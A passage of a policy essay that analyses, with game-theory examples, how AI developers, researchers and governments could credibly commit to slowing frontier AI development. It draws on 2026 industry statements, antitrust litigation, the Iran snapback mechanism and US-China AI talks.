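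Han and colleagues then let developers agree in pairs to be careful. The agreement binds them only if both accept it. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution can punish the cheat by slowing it down. A developer that punishes its rival also slows itself down. Developers may refuse to commit, and those that refuse are not punished for being careless.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy whoever was doing best, to see which behaviour would spread. At intermediate risks, the most successful developers committed, were careful with partners that had also committed, and punished those that cheated. They were careless with developers that refused to commit. Refusing therefore brought no advantage, for the same reason as under a pledge that needs all four signatures. When punishing hurt the punisher a lot compared with the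 harm it did to the cheat, some developers made commitments and broke them.

Punishing every careless developer, whether or not it had made a commitment, worked less well in the model. Sanctions that were cheap to impose and effective also stopped developers from taking risks that were beneficial on average. Weak sanctions left carelessness common at intermediate levels of risk. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators who don't know how dangerous a technology is can do better by enforcing voluntary agreements than by punishing all risk-taking.

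That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the careless developer. At a 20% risk, both developers do better by skipping precautions, so Han and colleagues count skipping them as the best outcome for society. If a disaster could kill people who had no part in the race, a 20% risk would be far too high, and letting developers opt out of the agreement would be a serious flaw.

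The model also assumes that a developer can see when its partner has cheated and can then slow that partner down. An AI company often can't see what its rival is training and has no obvious way to slow it down. Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts, but a contract between competitors to develop products more slowly may be illegal. The model's developers also learn by copying what succeeds over many races, whereas a race to build the first superintelligent system might happen only once.

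### Researchers instead of companies

Employees could make a conditional pledge without waiting for their employers. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed that each researcher promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every leading company made the same promise. Researchers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposed companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

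Organisers would first ask researchers what terms they might accept. They would then build a website that verified each person's employer and kept names secret unless the pledge took effect. The site would publish a running total for each company without naming it. Even if the totals never reached the threshold, they would show how many researchers were willing to risk their careers, which is better evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter.

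The pledge protects researchers from walking out alone, but they could still lose their jobs if they walk out together. Those on certain US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face attention from their government. According to the proposal, no method of checking a work email address is free of risk, so even before the pledge takes effect, an employer might discover who has signed.

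Requiring signatures from every company also makes the pledge unlikely to take effect. If each of the seven had an independent 70% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that all seven would reach it would be about 8%. Dropping the two Chinese companies would raise that to 17%, but American researchers might then refuse to sign because their Chinese competitors would keep working.

Researchers would also have to be able to withdraw, at least when they changed jobs. If they could withdraw at any time, they would risk little by signing until the total neared the threshold, and the less committed would withdraw then. After the names became public, only embarrassment would stop a signatory from going back to work. A commenter on the proposal raised the further problem that progress may come to depend more on computing power than on researchers. If AI systems take over more of the research,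 a walkout will be a weaker threat.

### Slowing down in small steps

A developer that gives up only a little at a time has less to fear from a rival's cheating. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that companies agree on a minimum gap between their frontier releases and lengthen it gradually. They might add two weeks after each release until the gap reached 12 or 24 weeks, and use the extra time for safety tests. If one company broke the agreement, the others could shorten their gaps again. The proposal compares this to nuclear arms treaties that first set limits and then lowered them over several years.

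Suppose each company normally releases a frontier model every six weeks. Under the agreement, it would wait 8 weeks before its next release, 10 before the one after that, and 12 before each later one. Its fifth release would come after 54 weeks instead of 30. But it would risk only a two-week delay at first, and it would see whether its rivals had kept their word before risking more. Release dates are public, so it would not need inspectors to check.

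The plan's main limitation is that it restricts only releases, which are easy to check. A company could wait 12 weeks to release a model while its own researchers used it to build the next one. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests that such a plan might achieve little if research continued. A company could also describe a major new model as a minor update. The proposal acknowledges that the agreement would need thresholds for capability or computing power to prevent this.

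### What the companies' leaders agreed to in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asks only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and the signatories promised nothing about their own work. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the Trump administration's unpredictable restrictions on new models.

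The signatures still carried some information. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed, as did Amodei, and Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In the stag hunt, a developer needs to be 80% sure that its rivals will slow down before it does the same, and a public list of senior people who want that option might bring it closer to that threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, the list would make no difference, because a developer does better by racing even when it knows its rivals will slow down.

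Amodei's plan of 12 September went further. Its first step was to place outside evaluators inside each company, and this was the only step that Anthropic committed to take alone. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

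The second step would be a joint promise to slow down, but Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China before Chinese projects pull ahead. Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* cites an estimate by Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, that Chinese models were about six months behind. If he was right, American companies could gain at most about half a year by slowing down among themselves, and the rest of that year or two would depend on China.

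Amodei's rivals answered within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Hassabis said the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse the plan that day. He and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a White House proposal for a public-private AI regulator, and the proposal stalled. This account comes from Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

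| Leader | What he promised | What he endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators | Joint limits on pace; agreements between governments |
| Altman, OpenAI | Outside evaluators | A slower pace; federal safety standards |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | Nothing specific | Amodei's argument |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | The direction of Amodei's plan |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Nothing specific | Not the plan; he had opposed new oversight |

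None of them promised to slow down by a stated amount or said what his rivals would have to do before he slowed down. Altman could later say that OpenAI was pacing itself while Amodei said it wasn't, and both could be right by their own definitions. To turn these endorsements into a conditional pledge, someone would first have to define a unit of progress, such as the computing power used for research or the time between model generations.

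### When slowing down together is illegal

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A law covering some joint research offers only partial protection. Alaga and Schuett caution that US courts may not accept an anticompetitive agreement's public benefit as a defence. The European Union has a similar prohibition on anticompetitive agreements.

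Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need one to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The two positions are compatible because Lehane was talking about safety work, while Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes Amodei's request as covering talks about joint limits on pace. Sharing test methods is much easier to defend than agreeing to release better products later. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks companies already have more room for collective safety work than one would think from the argument over the waiver.

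On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to improve competing products more slowly, even though the companies had signed nothing. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. On their account, the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

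The plaintiffs want three times their losses and an order to stop the alleged conduct. A court may well decide that several chief executives did not form an agreement by praising an essay. But the case shows why companies might avoid the precise terms that would make a joint promise credible. A post saying "Dario is right" is much weaker evidence for the plaintiffs than a contract stating how far each company must slow down, how the others would check and what a company would pay for cheating.

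In the four-developer example, suppose that signing the pledge brings a one-in-ten chance of having to pay 60 in a lawsuit. That costs 6 on average, more than the 5 that each developer gains from a joint slowdown, so none of them signs. The threat of a lawsuit discourages signing more than it discourages cheating, because a developer that signed and then secretly raced could still be liable for the agreement. If nobody kept the agreement, consumers would have lost nothing, so the companies' best defence might be to prove that they never slowed down.

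Before this case, Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of competition law might deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation, and looked for ways to adapt US policy without abandoning its core principles. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat a joint slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

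Opponents of an antitrust waiver believe it would let AI companies form a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said in a reply to Amodei quoted by the Los Angeles Times that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver".

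This objection also limits what a joint promise can reveal about the developers who sign it. Suppose each developer gains 5 from slowing down together, of which 4 comes from weaker competition and 1 from reduced danger. A developer that cared nothing about safety would still gain 4, so it would sign as readily as a cautious one. The public may still want the slowdown, but the signatures don't prove caution, since the developers may simply be protecting their profits. Slowing down alone is better evidence of caution because it gives rivals an advantage.

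A government could reduce this problem by approving a particular agreement instead of exempting all talks between the companies. It could require the companies to publish the terms, forbid them to discuss prices, and end the approval after a year unless an independent body found that the slowdown had improved safety. State lawmakers have encouraged cooperation without offering this protection. In a letter dated 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws called on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

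### Developers that stay out

A pledge among willing companies leaves the others free to race. Alaga and Schuett note that even a single developer outside a voluntary scheme might cause severe harm. They also advise members not to retaliate against outsiders, because retaliation would increase the legal risk. That advice rules out one of the few penalties private companies could impose on a rival that refused to join.

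Amodei thinks regulating all US frontier companies works best because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The article objects that only large, established companies could afford to comply. Limiting the rules to companies with very large training runs would partly address that objection, but a newcomer would still face them as soon as it became a serious competitor.

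Without regulation, members would need a clause that released them if an outsider came too close. This clause would have the same problems as Anthropic's old escape clause, and a member that wanted to race would be quick to claim that an outsider had triggered it. An auditor could check how close the outsider was, but only if the outsider had released a model to test.

### What existed by December

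Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that they wanted it to resemble the private organisation that oversees US brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and that it would have no government oversight. According to Li, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the White House did more.

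The body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The organisers had not decided whether the body would test models itself. They expected Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, to fall outside the first round of evaluations.

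In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the companies. They agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and common technical standards, and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

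More American companies joined the White House Accord, including both Meta and SpaceX. On 3 December, its signatories and officials set dates to carry it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that later date, each would also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

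As reported, none of these three arrangements limits the pace of development or commits a company to slow down once its rivals agree to do the same. The arrangements could still supply parts of such a pledge. If the new standards body did its own testing, it could act as the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett wanted, and the accord already brings together most of the leading American developers. But those developers would need to agree on a limit and on what should trigger it, and they would probably want the government's permission before discussing either.

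## Whether a state can bind itself

A government that allowed AI companies to slow down together could also enforce the agreement by fining or closing any company that cheated. No authority can force the United States or China to keep an agreement, so a state that wants its rivals to believe its promise has to bind itself.

Patell and Guest analyse this problem for a promise about using powerful AI, rather than one about slowing its development. They consider a future in which the United States builds AI so capable that the country could impose its will on every other indefinitely, which they call a decisive strategic advantage. They aren't sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared it might attack before the AI was ready. They therefore ask how the United States could credibly promise never to use the advantage to threaten another country's survival. They assume that the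 United States keeps developing AI in the meantime, and set aside the alternative of agreeing not to build such a system.

Much of their reasoning still applies to a slowdown, because both promises require a government to give up something it will later be tempted to take. The main difference is that a state tempted to break a promise to slow down has rivals that can still respond by racing or imposing sanctions, whereas a state that already has overwhelming power may be able to ignore them.

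Rivals would probably expect either promise to cover private companies too. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A pledge that left companies out might therefore not reassure the Chinese government.

### A promise made under threat of attack

The game has two players, a state that expects to gain the advantage and a rival that fears it. The state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the state knows which. It moves first by sending a signal, such as accepting a penalty *m* for breaking its promise. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the state gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

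Each side loses *c* in an attack. If a state exploits its rival, the rival loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*. An aggressive state gains *V*<sub>D</sub> from exploiting its rival, while a restrained state gains nothing. Suppose *c* is 10, *V*<sub>B</sub> is 100 and *V*<sub>D</sub> is 50.

| What happens | Restrained state | Aggressive state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −10 | −10 | −10 |
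| The rival waits and the state holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rival waits and the state exploits its advantage | −*m* | 50 − *m* | −100 |

With a penalty of 60, an aggressive state would lose 10 by exploiting its advantage, so it holds back. The rival can safely wait without knowing which type of state it faces. With a penalty of 30, the aggressive state would gain 20, so it breaks its promise. Both types hold back only if the penalty *m* is at least as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>. The same condition applied to the racing developer in the company example, and it applies directly to a promise to slow down.

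However, the rival can't learn the state's type from the size of the penalty. If only restrained states made the promise, the rival would attack any state that refused, so an aggressive state would lose 10 by refusing. If it promises, it avoids the attack and can then either hold back, which brings 0, or exploit its advantage, which brings 50 − *m*. Because it can always hold back, it never ends up below 0, so it makes the promise however large the penalty is.

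The racing developer in the company example sometimes preferred to make no promise, because it could then race freely. An aggressive state does not have that option here. But a government that refused to promise a slowdown might face only distrust, and a well-chosen penalty could then still separate racing governments from cautious ones. So the finding that no signal separates the types applies to slowdown promises only if rivals would respond drastically to a refusal.

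Sunk costs fail to signal restraint here because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being believed. A restrained state would spend up to 10 to avoid an attack, while an aggressive one would spend up to 60, because it could then also take 50. The same problem probably applies to an AI slowdown, since a state that plans to race in secret gains more than an honest one when its rival slows down.

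Patell and Guest find that tied hands can separate the types under an added assumption, that an aggressive state counts leaving its advantage unused as a loss of *r* because its rival might catch up. The types separate if *r* is at least *c* and *m* is at least *V*<sub>D</sub> + *c*. With *r* at 20 and *m* at 65, an aggressive state would lose 20 by promising and holding back, 15 by promising and exploiting its advantage, and 10 by refusing and fighting a war now. It therefore refuses, while a restrained state promises and loses nothing.

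This requires a state that would rather go to war at once than live beside a rival it could have crushed. Some governments may think that way, but if it worked, the rival would identify the aggressive state and attack it. If the penalty binds both aggressive and unaggressive states, the rival can't tell which it faces, and there is no war. Two governments that want a slowdown should likewise worry less about reading each other's motives than about making the penalty large enough.

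### When the gain or the government changes

In the basic game, the gain, the penalty and the state's type stay the same between the time the state makes its promise and the time it is tempted to break it. The game therefore leaves out the shifts in power and type that Patell and Guest warn about.

A power shift can shrink the penalty as well as raise the gain. Suppose that, when the state makes its promise, the gain *V*<sub>D</sub> is 50 and the penalty is 60, of which other countries would impose 40 and voters at home 20. If AI then doubles the gain and makes the state so strong that it no longer needs other countries, the gain rises to 100 and the penalty falls to 20. Even the 20 is doubtful, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if they think their country benefits. A country that preferred being admired to ruling as a tyrant would still lose something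 by breaking its promise, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to deter it.

A slowdown that both sides keep would ease the problem, because neither side could gain power from AI that nobody has built. The danger would return if one side secretly got far ahead, or when the agreement ended.

A change of president can be enough to shift a state's type. In 2015 the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. In May 2018, under a different president, it left the deal and announced that it would reimpose the sanctions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) recounts. Reading the first president's intentions accurately would not have helped Iran predict this. With AI, the prospect of dominance might itself cause a type shift by making leaders more aggressive.

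Suppose the rival is sure that the state is restrained today but sees a chance *p* that it will turn aggressive and exploit its advantage. The rival loses *pV*<sub>B</sub> on average if it waits and *c* if it attacks, so it waits only if *p* is at most *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. If it would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being exploited, it tolerates at most a 10% chance that the state will turn aggressive. A 3% chance each year would reach about 9% after three years and 11% after four, so the rival would trust a three-year promise but not a four-year one.

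This calculation assumes that a state that turns aggressive always exploits its advantage. But a penalty at least as large as the new leaders' gain would deter them, as it does in the basic game. The bound therefore matters when the promise depends on the character of the people in charge, or when the penalty was large enough to deter the old leaders but is too small to deter the new ones. If the penalty would still deter half of all aggressive successors, the rival could tolerate a 20% chance of a change instead of 10%.

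The limit also changes when the rival's alternative is to resume racing instead of going to war. It then depends heavily on whether governments fear AI itself or only losing to each other. With the extinction risks in Carlsmith's illustration, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to rush. A country that feared only defeat would stop holding back at a much lower probability.

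### What the rival doesn't know

The game also assumes the rival is certain that the state will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest argue that real governments would be much less certain, and therefore easier to reassure.

Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then exploit it. The rival's overall risk of disaster is 15%, but it can tolerate only 10%. The United States therefore has to persuade the rival that the chance of exploitation is no more than 40%. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the United States would have to bring that chance down to 10%.

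The promise also may not have to last forever. If the rival expects to catch up in two years, a 3% annual chance that the state changes its mind adds up to only about 6%. And the harm to the rival from attacking a nuclear-armed country could be far more than a tenth of the harm it fears from exploitation. If it were 80% as large, the rival would tolerate up to an 80% chance of exploitation before attacking.

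These are good reasons to think the basic game is too pessimistic, but doubt about the United States' advantage could disappear quickly. If an American breakthrough removed it, a 40% chance of exploitation, which had been acceptable, would suddenly be four times the acceptable level. Governments would then need a stronger commitment at short notice, in the middle of a crisis. A rival can also overestimate the danger and attack over an advantage that the United States would never have gained.

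### Rules that a government sets for itself

Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose could begin soon. Congress could insist that the president consult it before a first strike, so a president who broke the promise would also have to defy Congress. The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave.

Such laws need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have made presidents consult Congress before a significant armed conflict, which it defined as a combat operation lasting more than a week and involving members of the armed forces. An attack by AI weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could be over in hours and involve no soldiers. The law on covert action has gaps too. It normally requires the president to notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation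 begins, but presidents can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders or give it later.

A government has the same trouble binding itself as Anthropic had with its scaling policy, because whoever makes a rule can usually repeal it. Repealing a law is slower and more public than editing a company document, so rivals get some warning. That may be enough for a slowdown if rivals could respond before the state got far ahead. Some measures could backfire. If the Pentagon published new restrictions on secret AI weapons, rivals might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon.

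### Chips held abroad

A state could instead deposit a valuable asset that it would forfeit if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which an independent third party holds the asset. The deposit is a reducible cost in Quek's terms, and it doesn't depend on angry voters or on allies willing to impose sanctions. It still has to be worth at least *V*<sub>D</sub>, and few assets are worth as much as world dominance.

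It is also hard to decide when the state should get the deposit back. If the holder returns money after five years, an aggressive state can behave well for five years and attack in the sixth. Computer chips avoid this problem because a state can use them while another country holds them. The United States could place many AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

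Chips look better suited to a slowdown than to the promise that Patell and Guest have in mind, because a state needs them to race. Suppose a state keeps 60% of its AI computing power abroad. If it starts a forbidden training run and the host cuts the power, it loses valuable property and also gains less by cheating, because it has to race with the remaining 40%. But if it builds enough new data centres at home to double its total, the share abroad falls to 30%, so it would have to keep placing more chips abroad to maintain the commitment.

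The weak point is the host, which has to notice a breach and be willing to anger a superpower that could offer it money or protection to ignore the breach. The depositor might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest note that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the depositor would have to strike both countries at once. But if the depositor were only training a model in secret, the host would have no such obvious moment to act.

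### The snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

A penalty that took effect automatically would not depend on anyone's willingness to impose it. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts power to important military data centres when it detects that their owner has launched a first strike. They cite the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran deal as a partial precedent.

The countries negotiating with Iran wanted to lift United Nations sanctions but feared that they could never restore them if Iran cheated. New sanctions would need nine votes in the Security Council, and any of its five permanent members could veto them. The negotiators therefore arranged for the old sanctions to return by default after a complaint. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) explains that any country in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The old sanctions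 would then return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

Galbraith says that designing any such trigger means choosing who can activate it, what standard they have to apply, and how long it takes to work. The negotiators made all three choices in the accuser's favor. A single country could activate the trigger if it believed there had been a serious breach, and then had to wait only a month. She thought this was worth it for Iran but recommended higher thresholds in most future cases, since a low one gives little protection against an arbitrary accusation.

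The first attempt to use the snapback failed. The United States tried to activate it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that it still had the right to do so. The remaining participants from the original negotiating group disagreed, and the UN secretary-general declined to act while the matter was uncertain.

In the second attempt, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. Russia and China opposed the move throughout but could not block it, whereas either could have vetoed an ordinary sanctions resolution.

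The prospect of this penalty had not kept Iran within the limits. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) reports that Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and had accumulated nearly fifty times its permitted stockpile. A penalty that somebody has to choose to trigger is only partly automatic, and the Europeans triggered this one six years after inspectors first found Iran over the limits in July 2019. They had reasons to wait, and even in 2025 they offered to postpone the snapback if Iran resumed talks and met other conditions.

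Iran also had less to lose by then. It argued that after the United States left, the other parties had failed to preserve the benefits the deal had promised. The snapback could take away only the sanctions relief that Iran still had. The deal also had no equivalent penalty for the United States, so Iran could retaliate only by breaking its own limits. In a slowdown agreement between two powers, each would need to have something to lose by breaking it.

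Enforcement has been even weaker since the sanctions returned. China, Iran and Russia regard the snapback as void, partly because, they say, the Europeans had broken their own commitments. The secretary-general proposed experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council never approved them. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. The sanctions committee had no chair and could do no work (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). Britain insisted that the sanctions still bound every country, and France was considering how to enforce them. One option was a monitoring team outside the UN (NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*). In December Iran still insisted that the whole resolution had expired in October 2025 (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired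 resolution 2231*).

The negotiators had ensured that a veto could not block the penalty, but a veto could still block the people who were supposed to monitor it. In the game, a penalty of 60 is enough to deter a violation that gains a state 50. If countries that account for half of the penalty's effect refuse to apply it, it falls to 30, which is too small to deter the violation. Either the United States or China could use its Security Council veto to obstruct a monitoring panel whose mandate the Council had to renew.

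By late October 2026, international inspectors still had no access to Iran's main nuclear sites and could not account for its most highly enriched uranium, as NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reported. The snapback does not explain all of this, since Israel and the United States had bombed the sites in June 2025, before the Europeans triggered it, and a new war began in February 2026. But Iran did respond to the returning sanctions by moving to suspend an agreement with the inspectors. Imposing a penalty can therefore reduce the accuser's ability to see what happens next.

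A physical switch could work without a committee to enforce it, but it would have to detect attacks correctly. Patell and Guest warn that an enemy could fake evidence of an attack to shut down an innocent state's data centres. A human override would protect against such mistakes, but a powerful state might use it to escape punishment. The state could also build new systems without a switch.

### Taking the option away

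In principle, a state could avoid the problem of choosing a penalty by making exploitation impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. If it worked, neither a larger temptation nor a more aggressive president would matter.

They consider AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that have them but refuse to use them for conquest, whatever their operators ask. They also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. These weapons would need to recognise an attack reliably, and their owner would have a strong reason to fake one. It would be easier to build a missile that disables itself when it crosses a certain border, because it only needs to determine its location.

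Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably, and someone with access to its weights can easily remove its training to refuse. An AI system that can't design weapons could still help with general research that leads to weapons, and banning that research would mean losing many of AI's benefits. Each system would also have to refuse to help build an unrestricted successor. A mechanism strong enough to guarantee that over many generations would make it harder to correct any mistakes the designers made in the systems' goals.

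The rival would also have to believe that the systems it knows about are harmless and that no others exist. If it is 95% sure of each, and the two judgements are independent, it is about 90% sure of both, which just meets the limit in the earlier example. If it is 90% sure of each, it is only 81% sure of both, and it would attack if it expected any hidden system to be used against it.

To bind itself to a slowdown, a state would have to remove its option to do large-scale training, which depends on buildings and chips that are easier to check than an AI system's inclinations. Patell and Guest mention limits built into the chips, but the designers of one such technology think it may need several more years of development. Meanwhile, a state could leave data centres unbuilt or dismantle some of its existing ones. It could later build or rebuild them, so the guarantee would last only about as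 long as construction takes. If construction took two years and the rival could see it begin, the rival would have up to two years to respond.

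## Government pledges, verification and precedent

Neither the United States nor China has promised to slow AI development, and in September 2026 President Trump came close to ruling it out. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his new name for AI, "exactly where it is". He also vowed never to "stifle" it.

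### A president's promise not to slow down

A promise to leave AI companies alone binds a leader just as a promise to restrain them does. Suppose voters become frightened of AI, and a president would gain 5 points of approval by slowing the companies down. If he would lose 7 points for breaking his promise to leave them alone, he does better to let them continue, although he would have slowed them down without that promise.

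Trump may face a smaller political penalty for reversing his position, because new information removed most of the penalty in Levy and colleagues' experiment. A serious accident would give him new information to cite. An agreement with China would address his objection that rules at home would help China win. He could also say that his new rules were too mild to be stifling.

By 20 November Trump had started to use these exits. He told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super", and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", which KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described as a new move for him. He gave no details. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Pressure at home had also changed. KJZZ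 reported that technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that midterm voters in both parties had opposed unlimited growth in data centres.

Trump's change of position makes a slowdown more likely, but it also makes a promise of one less credible, because he moved from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to joint guardrails in about eight weeks and could move back just as quickly. He also still says that "whoever wins SI wins". He can keep saying that while accepting moderate safety rules, but if he slowed the leading American companies, he would have to explain why winning no longer matters so much.

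### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The September summit between the US and China produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except for what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, called the technology artificial intelligence throughout.

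The two governments differ more on where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

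| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Wider aim | No global governance | A central role for the United Nations |

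Neither statement limits what anyone may build. The White House did not define what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. The channel could still carry a costly signal if a government used it to report an accident at one of its own companies. Such a report would embarrass the government and reveal a weakness, so a rival would have some reason to believe it. Using the channel only to complain about the other side's models would not send a costly signal, because the government would give up nothing by complaining.

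China's commerce ministry says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the US-China AI dialogue and held its first session in September (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

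Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The AsiaOne, KJZZ and VOA reports on the summit mention no separate result from the dialogue session due that month.

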